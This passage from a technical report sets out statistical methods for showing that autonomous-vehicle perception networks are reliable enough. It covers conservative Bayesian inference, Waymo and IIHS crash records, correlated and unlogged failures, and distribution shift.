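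Leaving out evidence can also be unsafe. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that ignoring details missing from the record, such as which kind of failure occurred, can give a more optimistic answer than taking them into account, even though ignoring them seems cautious. Assuming that demands are i.i.d., as every formula above does, can be unsafe in the same way.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues present CBI only as a way to make the inference step trustworthy, by removing assumptions that assessors make just for mathematical convenience. This improves on a uniform or Jeffreys prior, both of which contain unstated opinion equivalent to evidence from thousands of demands. But a safety case for a neural network still depends on one number, the confidence a, and the development evidence does not yet provide a measured value for it.

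## Road and field records

When development evidence cannot supply a measured prior, a safety case can still use evidence from operation. Driverless taxis have now driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Whether that is enough depends on how rare the failure is. A large fleet can record a convincing number of minor crashes within months, but even 271 million miles is a short record for deaths.

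### One failure in a billion hours

The usual limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems is one in a billion flight hours. Two 1993 papers argued that testing cannot show that software meets such a limit: Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

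The binomial bound works for hours much as it does for demands. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

A test of practical length hardly distinguishes a good system from a bad one. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, a system that fails once in a million hours will still pass a 10,000-hour test 99% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in Bayesian terms. An assessor who starts with no useful prior and sees t hours without a failure should give the system only an even chance of surviving another t hours. The chance of surviving s more hours is t/(t + s), so after 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a billion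 more is about 1 in 100,000.

Butler and Finelli also considered getting round the problem by combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. Three detectors that each fail on 1 demand in 1,000 would all fail on 1 in a billion if their failures were independent. But if 1% of each detector's failures came from scenes that defeat all three, they would all fail on at least 1 demand in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Showing by test that such shared failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the combined system.

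### Miles without a death

Human drivers set a much easier standard. In the United States there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 25 miles an hour, the hourly rate is about 270 times the airliner limit. The RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a driverless fleet must travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That distance is 3.0 divided by the human death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover it. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* uses a target of one fatal crash per 100 million miles and gets 300 million miles.

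Showing an improvement takes much longer, because it means distinguishing two similar rates. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one, the fleet needs to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing any improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. The hundred cars would need 500 years to drive 11 billion miles.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues reworked the problem with CBI. They assume that every mile carries the same, independent chance of a fatal event, and that neither the vehicle nor its roads change. Before road testing begins, their assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is already a hundred times safer than human drivers, and certain that its rate of fatal events is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or an engine can always fail.

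The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues report the figures for no deaths, and the other CBI figures follow from their formula.

| Fatal events so far | Without a prior | CBI, 90% prior confidence | CBI, 10% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 69 million | 476 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.6 billion | 2.0 billion |
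| 2 | 578 million | 3.0 billion | 3.4 billion |

The favourable prior saves 206 million miles if nobody dies. After a single death it more than triples the distance required, just as one failure made the detector's favourable prior a disadvantage. If a company reached its 69 million miles, had one fatal crash, attributed it to bad luck and continued on the same prior, it would need another 1.5 billion miles.

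Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from safety subsystems with a simple job, such as bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. Road experience casts some doubt on this, because although the program that stops a car may be simple, knowing where it is safe to stop requires much of the perception that the subsystem was supposed to do without. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review in Understanding AI of crash reports by the robotaxi company Waymo, found that most of the vehicles' possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell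 more than 15 feet.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is more practical when the target is modest. A farm or factory vehicle that must fail at most once in 1,000 miles needs only about 830 miles of driving if there is already 90% confidence that its failure rate is ten times lower than the target.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its data page compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table restates the main results as counts, with 95% Poisson intervals calculated from those counts by treating the human rate as exactly known.

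| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The reductions are too large to be due to chance. Waymo also fairly points out that its own crash count limits the precision, so a larger sample of human driving would barely improve it.

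The figures for single cities are weaker. The page lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where the fleet had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet no better than them would have a 15% chance of having none. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's federal report of a collision in Atlanta in October 2026. A speeding car hit another vehicle and then a stationary Waymo, and two of the speeding car's passengers alleged serious injuries. One serious crash within the 8.6 million miles would have cut the 100% reduction to about 47%.

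Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three of the unknown crashes were serious, the count would double and the reduction in serious crashes would fall to 90%, which is still large.

Estimating the human crash rate involves more judgement. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary widely within a city. It cannot adjust for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow.

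Quartz (2026) adds that the vehicles drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The totals also combine many software releases, so they do not describe the current release alone.

### The insurance institute's count

For years, Waymo's own researchers produced the main comparisons between its cars and human drivers. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* accepts that outside analyses would be more credible, but points out that the data were open to anyone. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published an outside analysis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines the crash reports that US regulators required from operators of driverless vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024.

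Those reports include scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes in which a human was driving, which left 736 crashes from all companies. They read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Those driverless Waymos had driven 50 million miles by then, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

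Waymo did worse than human drivers only in Austin, with 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48. But the Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so Waymo's true rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was also 19% above the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes. Over Waymo's longer record, human drivers would have had 65 crashes that injured cyclists, and Waymo's cars had nine.

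The study's chief weakness is that it relies on guesses about what a driver would have reported, based on narratives that the companies wrote and partly redacted. Counting every "maybe" as a "yes" makes the result less favourable to Waymo. The human figures have problems too. In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be the reason. Another possible reason is that the study's human drivers come from the whole urban region, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the dense city.

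The human benchmark depends heavily on the choice of region. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes around San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's corrected benchmark for the area is 6.71, more than five times as high. Across all cities the two benchmarks are 1.49 and 3.77. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 55% below the first and 82% below the second. The comparison with 1.49 is unfair to Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that human drivers would not report. Even that comparison shows a large reduction, so the finding of a large reduction is secure, but its size is less certain than an interval of 79% to 85% suggests.

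Some of the reduction in injuries does not come from driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Koopman notes that newer cars do much better than the average American car, which is about twelve years old. Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a vehicle "safe". IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

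The IIHS study still relies on Waymo for its mileage data, because no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage and Waymo's competitors publish little or none. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common standard for judging safety claims. Waymo's results therefore don't provide evidence about any other company's vehicles.

### Deaths are still too few to count

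Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it left the road to park, was thrown in front of another car and died. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. Counting both crashes, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the 1.09 that the fleet had to beat. On Zhao, Salako and colleagues' favourable prior, two fatal crashes would raise the required distance to 3 billion miles, eleven times what Waymo has driven.

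That test is too harsh in one respect. The 1.09 counts each death once, whereas the Waymo count includes every fatal crash involving one of its vehicles. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate they would have been in about six over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record is some evidence in Waymo's favour but does not meet the usual 5% threshold. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report deaths separately. The absence of deaths in the IIHS sample is weaker evidence still, since human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over 50 million miles.

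The count can also change for reasons unrelated to the vehicle's driving. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a similar crash in Los Angeles, where a car hit a pedestrian and then swerved into a Waymo. Both happened after the June cut-off, and Dallas is outside the five areas. Excluding crashes that a Waymo did not cause would be reasonable only if the human figures also excluded crashes that those drivers did not cause, which police data rarely allow.

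The difference between the evidence on injuries and on deaths explains much of the public disagreement. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) discusses Jonathan Slotkin's comparison of Waymo's first 100 million miles to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment plainly works. The comparison is sound for injuries, where the fleet has 183 crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,000. The fleet has driven far too few miles to support the same conclusion about deaths. The title of Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) is therefore now correct only for deaths.

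### What a crash record reveals about one network

Crash counts reflect the whole vehicle, its remote helpers and the drivers around it. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, someone ran into it from another direction, and in two, nobody hit it. Fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. There was only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might bear some responsibility. It braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before striking a child near a school in Santa Monica.

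Almost none of those crashes is evidence of whether a camera network recognised an obstacle. If a fleet with this report's obstacle detector had driven the same 271 million miles at an average of 20 miles an hour, the detector would have labelled about 490 billion images. With a pfd of 0.0001, it would have mislabelled about 49 million of them, but other sensors, later images and cautious driving would have kept nearly all of those errors from causing a crash. The crash record might have been much the same with a pfd ten times higher or lower.

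A good road record can support the claim at the top of a safety case without supporting the claim about the detector several levels below, because another sensor may be masking the detector's errors. If the builders remove that sensor, the record no longer applies to the vehicle. Someone has to check the network's outputs to learn its probability of failure on demand (pfd).

### Shadow operation

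Shadow operation is one way to test a new network on real roads. The network receives live camera images while a human or an older system drives. The vehicle stores the network's outputs without acting on them, so the network's mistakes cannot hurt anyone. Engineers later compare the outputs with what was really there. The images come from the vehicle's actual routes. If each car meets twenty obstacles an hour, a hundred cars would need about 15 hours each to collect the 30,000 encounters required for a pfd of 0.0001 per encounter.

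Judging those encounters takes longer than collecting them. The human driver's behaviour is a poor guide to the right answer, because drivers do not react to a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, or to one they have not seen. Engineers can instead compare the network with a second sensor, such as a laser scanner, and have people label only the images where the two disagree. An obstacle that both miss then counts as a success, so the engineers must also check a random sample of the images where the two agree, as with wrong labels in a test set.

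Shadow operation also cannot show what happens when the network is in control. If the detector then reacts late, the car gets closer to the obstacle, and the next image shows a scene that a careful human driver would never have produced. This matters less for a detector than for software that plans the route, but a clean shadow record still covers only images recorded while the network was not in control.

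Test drives with a human ready to take control are closer to real use. Companies often point to a falling rate of human takeovers as a sign of safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues think extrapolating that trend is useful for planning a test programme, but argue against basing safety decisions on it.

### Staged deployment and who carries the risk

Companies usually start with a few self-driving cars in a small area and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, worked out when this approach is sound. At each stage, a company needs only enough confidence in the vehicle's safety for the next stage, not for the vehicle's whole life, and a stage without accidents supplies the confidence for a longer one.

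Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle with a clean record has no fault that could cause a serious crash. Under the worst-case formula for passing the next m demands, the minimum chance of avoiding such a crash then depends only on the length of the next stage relative to the record so far. It is 97% for a stage as long as the record and 99.6% for one a tenth as long. The worst-case risk of a million-mile stage therefore falls as the record grows, but a company that keeps doubling its mileage faces the same worst-case risk at each step.

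Waymo grew fast early on by this measure. It had driven about 0.9 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2022. It added 9 million in 2023, nearly ten times its previous total, and another 40 million in 2024.

The argument is weakest at the start, when there is no driving record. The minimum is then the assessor's prior confidence of 90%, so the first miles on public roads depend entirely on the development evidence. Shadow operation and supervised driving can supply some of the missing record if the conditions are close enough to driverless use. Supervision does not remove the danger, though. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian.

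A small first fleet limits the harm from a fault that every car shares. Waymo had to recall its robotaxis in June 2026 because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A fleet of fifty cars with that fault would have entered far fewer sites before anyone noticed.

The ethical objection to staged deployment is that it puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk without their consent while the company gathers evidence. To estimate the harm, suppose that a new fleet has three times the human rate of serious crashes and that the regulator halts it at the sixth. The human rate in Waymo's benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, so the fleet would have its sixth serious crash after about 9.5 million miles on average. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, so the deployment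 would have caused about four extra serious crashes.

Waymo replies that waiting also leads to deaths, and cites RAND modelling in which deploying vehicles only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. This is a strong argument for expanding a fleet with Waymo's present record, but a weaker one for a company's first driverless miles. The modelled benefit depends on the vehicles already being better than human drivers, and at that stage nobody has evidence that they are.

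A favourable average may not convince the public either. Koopman expects people to judge robotaxis incident by incident for years. Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars, while pulling over, dragged a woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. A human driver had hit her first.

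## Failures that cluster and records that omit detail

Successive camera frames are not independent demands. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian who stays in view for four seconds appears in 120 frames. A camera running at that rate records a million frames in about nine hours of driving, but at twenty encounters with obstacles an hour, those frames cover only about 185 encounters. If a network handles all 185 correctly, the rule of three puts its pfd below 1.6% per encounter with 95% confidence. Treating the frames as a million independent demands would wrongly put the pfd below 0.000003 at the same confidence.

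Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, complained that much of the literature on software reliability did not seriously address dependence between failures, although real systems can easily violate the independence assumption. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, collect several reasons to expect failures to cluster. Inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so a system whose inputs change gradually can enter such a region and stay there for a while. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, making another failure more likely. This last reason applies to a tracker that carries its estimates from one frame to the next, but not to a detector that processes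 each image separately.

### The Klotz model

A model that the statistician J. Klotz published in 1973 describes clustering with one extra number. As before, the pfd is x. The new number, λ, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. For the overall share of failures to stay at x, the probability that a success is followed by a failure must then be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The chance of n successes in a row is

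$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If λ equals x, the previous outcome makes no difference, and the formula reduces to the usual (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger than x, failures come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − λ) demands. The long-run failure rate is the same, but the failure-free stretches between bursts are longer, so a test is more likely to fall entirely within one of them.

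The table applies the formula to an obstacle detector whose pfd is exactly 0.0001.

| λ | Average length of a burst | Chance of passing 29,956 demands | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent) | 1 | 5% | 29,956 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | 60,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74% | 300,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 97% | 3 million |
| 1 | endless | 99.99% | no number is enough |

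When λ is 1, every demand has the same result as the first, so a system that starts with a success never fails. A system with a pfd of 0.0001 then passes a test of any length with probability 0.9999. A detector that fails on every image in a rare kind of fog, and on no others, comes close to this. If such fog fills one day in 10,000, a one-day test will almost certainly miss it, whether it uses ten images or a million.

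In their 2020 framework, Zhao and colleagues reported that the effect of dependence is "believed" to be negligible when failures are absent or rare, but added that this needed further study, preferably with conservative methods. The belief is right if bursts are short. At λ = 0.1, testers need only about 11% more demands, and Salako and Zhao cite a 1996 analysis by Chen and Mills that also found little effect from mild correlation. But rarity alone does not make the effect negligible, because clustering multiplies the required number of demands by about 1/(1 − λ), however small the pfd is. A low λ is easy to believe for a reactor shutdown system whose demands come months apart and whose state resets in between, but hard to believe for consecutive video frames.

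A failure-free test cannot determine λ, because λ describes what happens after a failure and none occurred. The assessor therefore has to start with some belief about λ.

### Why more successes can lower confidence

Xingyu Zhao, lead author of the 2020 framework, later studied the problem with Kizito Salako in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their assessor has a full prior for the pfd but is only 90% sure that the demands are independent. The other 10% is split equally between positive dependence, where λ is greater than x and failures cluster, and negative dependence, where λ is less than x and failures tend to be isolated. CBI then finds the least favourable way to distribute these doubts over the possible values of x and λ.

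They tried three priors, each with an average pfd of 0.0001. With all three, the worst-case confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0001 at first stays close to the ordinary Bayesian figure. It then rises more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero, even though the system has never failed. How fast it falls depends on how much of the prior probability lies near a pfd of zero. After a million successes, their formula gives a confidence of about 1% for the prior with the least probability there, 17% for the next and 91% for the one with the most.

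Salako and Zhao's later paper covers an assessor who states only that the pfd is at most e with confidence a, as in the CBI examples for the obstacle detector. Let φ be the probability that this assessor gives to positive dependence, and suppose it is no more than 1 − a. The worst-case confidence in a bound b after n successes is then very nearly

$$\frac{a(1-e)^n}{a(1-e)^n + (1-a-\phi)(1-b)^n + \phi(1-b)}$$

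With a = 0.9, e = 0.00001 and b = 0.0001, a 5% doubt has the following effect.

| Successes without a failure | Confidence if demands are surely independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| 22,000 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 47% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

The three terms in the denominator represent three kinds of detector. The first is a good one, with a pfd of 0.00001. The second is slightly worse than the limit and fails independently, and the third is equally bad but has λ = 1. Early successes raise confidence because they mostly rule out the bad detector with independent failures. By about 22,000 successes, that detector has little probability left, and further successes mainly lower the probability of the good detector, which has a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 demands and about 1 chance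 in 22,000 of surviving a million. The detector with λ = 1 has a 0.9999 chance of a clean record however many demands there are. With a 5% doubt, the assessor never reaches 95% confidence, which would require a doubt below about 3.2%.

The fall in the figure is more reasonable than it sounds, because a detector with a pfd of 0.00001 should fail about ten times in a million demands, so a clean record of that length is suspicious. Salako and Zhao suggest ordinary explanations: the test inputs may have been too easy, the procedure for choosing them may never select the difficult ones, or the test oracle may be passing wrong outputs. The sensible response is to investigate the test. The calculation exaggerates the fall, because it puts all of the favourable belief at a pfd of exactly 0.00001 and none on lower values. An assessor who could justify some belief in much lower values would see a slower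 fall, as with the third of the full priors.

Allowing for negative dependence makes no visible difference to what can be concluded from a failure-free record. Such dependence might arise if testers always followed a hard demand with several easy ones. But for a detector with a pfd of 0.0001, λ can fall only from 0.0001 to zero, whereas it can rise to 1. Even at λ = 0, the chance of passing 29,956 demands is 5.0%.

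A very small doubt about positive dependence can greatly raise the bound. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system completes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the pfd is 0.000047. With a doubt of 0.35%, it is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. This happens because 99% confidence allows only 1% of doubt in total, and a record this long has already made the good system much less plausible.

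### Possible perfection and a few failures

Salako and Zhao show that if the pfd may be exactly zero, worst-case confidence keeps rising as successes accumulate, because fault-free software never becomes less plausible. The limit is a/(a + (1 − b)φ), where a is the prior confidence that the software has no faults. They use a = 0.7 for a reactor protection system. The limit is then 93% with a 5% doubt about positive dependence, and 98.6% with a 1% doubt. Strong prior confidence that the software is fault-free therefore brings the cautious and ordinary results much closer together.

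The agreement is still incomplete. After a very long clean record, only a perfect system and one with λ = 1 remain plausible, and further successes cannot distinguish them. Reaching 95% confidence requires φ to be less than about a/19. If φ is 5%, the assessor must therefore be about 95% sure that the system is perfect before the test begins, which makes the test unnecessary. If φ is as large as 1 − a, the worst-case confidence stays at about a however long the test runs.

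In any case, the reply doesn't help much with autonomous vehicle software, which Salako and Zhao do not expect to be fault-free.

An occasional failure may help the case for such software, because a failure followed by a success proves that λ is not 1. With λ = 1, the failures would have continued. If the assessor can justify a lower limit on the pfd, worst-case confidence can then rise towards certainty as successes accumulate. It rises slowly, and more slowly after consecutive failures than after the same number of isolated ones. It also depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. If all the failures are isolated, and the assessor's prior confidence in positive dependence was at least as great as the confidence that the system met its engineering target, worst-case confidence is zero however long the test goes on.

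The Klotz model is a crude description of driving. The chance of failure on each demand depends on the outcome of the previous demand but not on earlier ones, so the model cannot represent a detector that does badly every winter evening. λ also stays the same for the whole test. These calculations are therefore best used to check how much a claim depends on independence. Salako and Muhammad did this in their 2026 paper with a model that tracks false alarms and misses separately, and found the same rise and fall.

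A more practical response is to count larger units. Salako and Zhao allow one "execution" to be everything the software does over a stretch of time or distance, so a tester could count a whole encounter, or a whole journey, as one demand. This removes the dependence within each unit but leaves any dependence between units, as when several journeys take place in the same fog. It also makes the record much shorter, since the million frames become 185 encounters.

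### When the log omits the type of failure

A vehicle's log may record that a failure occurred but not whether it was a false alarm or a miss. Salako and Muhammad calculate how wrong an assessor can be if they ignore the distinction.

Their example is a safety monitor that either allows or blocks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes. Before operation, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total pfd is no more than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and is sure that false alarms and misses each have a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. These figures are illustrative, not derived from a vehicle's safety target. As long as nothing fails, leaving the type of failure out of the records does no harm, because there are no failures to classify.

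Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in some bound, and then fails once. Restoring that confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the assessor ignores the type of failure, and about 10 trillion if the assessor takes it into account. One vehicle making ten decisions a second would need about 32 years to reach 10 billion and 32,000 years to reach 10 trillion.

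The difference comes from which good monitors the assessor's beliefs allow. A good monitor could have a total pfd of about 10⁻¹⁰, which makes a failure of unspecified type unlikely but possible. If the failure was a miss, however, the least favourable good monitor misses only once in 10¹⁵ decisions, and nearly all its failures are false alarms. An observed miss is then about 100,000 times less probable than an unspecified failure, and counts that much more heavily against the belief that the monitor is good.

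If the assessor can justify a lower limit only on the total pfd, a good monitor might produce false alarms but never miss. One recorded miss then destroys the worst-case confidence, and no amount of further evidence can restore it, just as one failure did when the detector's pfd could be zero. An assessor with the same beliefs but a less detailed log would conclude that confidence could recover.

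The gap can be smaller than a thousandfold. In the earlier obstacle detector example, a single failure raised the requirement to about 54,000 demands in total, with a lower limit on the pfd of one in a million. If that limit applies to false alarms, and the assessor can rule out only miss rates below one in a billion, the requirement becomes about 59,000 demands if the failure was a false alarm and 136,000 if it was a miss.

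Salako and Muhammad propose working out the worst-case confidence for every combination of failure types consistent with the log, and claiming only the lowest. Two failures of unknown type could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. Claiming the lowest is safe because, under any single prior, the confidence based only on the number of failures is a weighted average of the confidences for the separate combinations, so it cannot be below the lowest of them. For the detector with one unexplained failure, the assessor would need 136,000 demands.

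This strictness is justified even though the calculation from the bare count is a correct worst case for someone who will never learn more. Suppose the assessor claims 95% confidence after 54,000 demands and an engineer then finds the footage of the failure. The worst-case confidence falls to 92% if the footage shows a false alarm and to about 1% if it shows a miss. Since either discovery would lower the figure, 95% is a poor basis for a decision. It is better to keep the footage where possible. In a large US field trial of connected-vehicle warning systems, the vehicles recorded sensor data ten times a second alongside synchronised video, and analysts reviewed the recordings later.

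### When the log omits the driving conditions

A record of miles and accidents also loses information if it leaves out where the miles were driven. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) compares a "black-box" model, which treats all miles alike, with a "white-box" model, which keeps a separate accident rate for each of five operating conditions. The white-box model also treats the share of driving in each condition as uncertain and updates it from the miles driven. In the paper's invented example, five identical cars drive 100 miles each without an accident. The black-box model's safety assessment becomes more optimistic, as expected, but the white-box model's becomes more pessimistic.

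The assessor had expected 10% of driving to take place in the most dangerous condition, but 127 of the 500 miles did, which raised the estimated share to about 23%. Popov's figures imply that this raised the average accident probability per mile from 0.0023 to 0.0025, despite the clean record. If the expected mix had stayed the same, the clean record would have lowered the average to about 0.0020.

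Whether the pessimism is justified depends on how the company chose its routes. If the 500 miles were typical of future use, they are evidence that the cars will meet dangerous conditions more often than expected. If the company chose difficult roads to test the cars harder, the miles are not evidence of where customers will drive, and the assessor should not update the mix.

Popov concludes that black-box predictions, including those made with CBI, can be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad accept the finding but blame the missing detail, since CBI's guarantee does not cover comparisons with a model that uses more of the record. They argue that CBI would have given conservative results if it had included the operating conditions.

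### Failures that nobody notices

The hardest failures to allow for are the ones nobody logs. In a test with labelled images, someone has tried to establish the right answer for every demand. On the road, people mostly notice failures that have consequences. A passenger will probably notice a false alarm that makes the car brake on an empty street. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, nobody files a report. Field records are therefore likely to leave out more misses than false alarms, even though misses are usually more dangerous.

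Even careful reviewers can find it hard to decide whether an output was right. Salako and Muhammad examine this problem for their safety monitor. Engineers can watch what happens after the monitor allows a manoeuvre, but when it intervenes, they cannot observe what would have happened without the intervention. A safe outcome after braking therefore does not prove that the braking was necessary. The engineers have to simulate the alternative, including how other drivers would have reacted, and their answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that these judgements are correct.

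Unnoticed failures affect the calculation much as clustered ones do. If nine in ten misses go unnoticed, the testers need about 300,000 demands without a recorded miss to show that the miss rate is below 0.0001. They would need the same number if every demand were checked but λ increased from its value for independent demands to 0.9. A log that never records failures has the same effect as λ = 1, because it stays clean however bad the detector is. A 5% suspicion that the log is broken in this way therefore makes confidence rise and fall in almost the same way as a 5% doubt about dependence.

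Engineers can test the quality of the log, unlike λ, without waiting for the detector to fail on the road. They can replay images on which the detector has already failed and count how many of those failures the monitoring process records. If it records all of 59 replayed failures, they can be 95% confident that it would record at least 95% of similar failures. However, engineers can replay only failures that somebody has already noticed, and the ones nobody noticed may be harder to catch.

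## New conditions and retrained networks

A record of demands and failures describes one network on one set of roads. Companies rarely keep either fixed for long, because they move vehicles to new towns and retrain networks to correct mistakes. The old record is still evidence after such a change, but whoever relies on it has to work out how much weight to give it.

New roads alone can push a detector over its limit, as with the cyclists in low sun. Suppose 99% of the obstacle detector's demands are easy, with a pfd of 0.00001, and 1% are hard, with a pfd of 0.001. The overall pfd is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.00002, a fifth of the limit. In a rainier region, where 10% of demands are hard, the overall pfd rises to about 0.00011. The detector exceeds its limit when the hard share passes 9.1%. Such a difference between the inputs on which the evidence was gathered and those met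 in use is called distribution shift.

The company can detect the shift long before it could detect the extra failures. If each encounter with an obstacle is a demand and the vehicle meets twenty obstacles an hour, five hours of driving in the new region should include about ten hard encounters instead of one. Detecting the rise in pfd from 0.00002 to 0.00011 would take tens of thousands of checked demands.

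### Two bounds on the new pfd

The sum above requires the pfd for each kind of demand, which an assessor seldom has. Two general bounds don't require it. Both hold because the network gets the same images wrong before and after the move, so only the probability of encountering one of them changes.

One bound uses the total variation distance between the two profiles, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single set of images. The wrongly classified images are one such set, so

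$$\text{pfd}_{\text{new}} \le \text{pfd}_{\text{old}} + TV$$

The other uses S, the largest factor by which any image has become more common:

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{new}} \le S \times \text{pfd}_{\text{old}}$$

In the example, the total variation distance is 0.09 and S is 10. The first bound is about 9%, which is useless. The second is 0.0002, less than twice the true figure. Neither formula can be tightened without knowing where the failures are. The pfd of the detector that failed only on cyclists in low sun rose tenfold to 0.0005 in a new town, and both bounds give exactly 0.0005 for that case.

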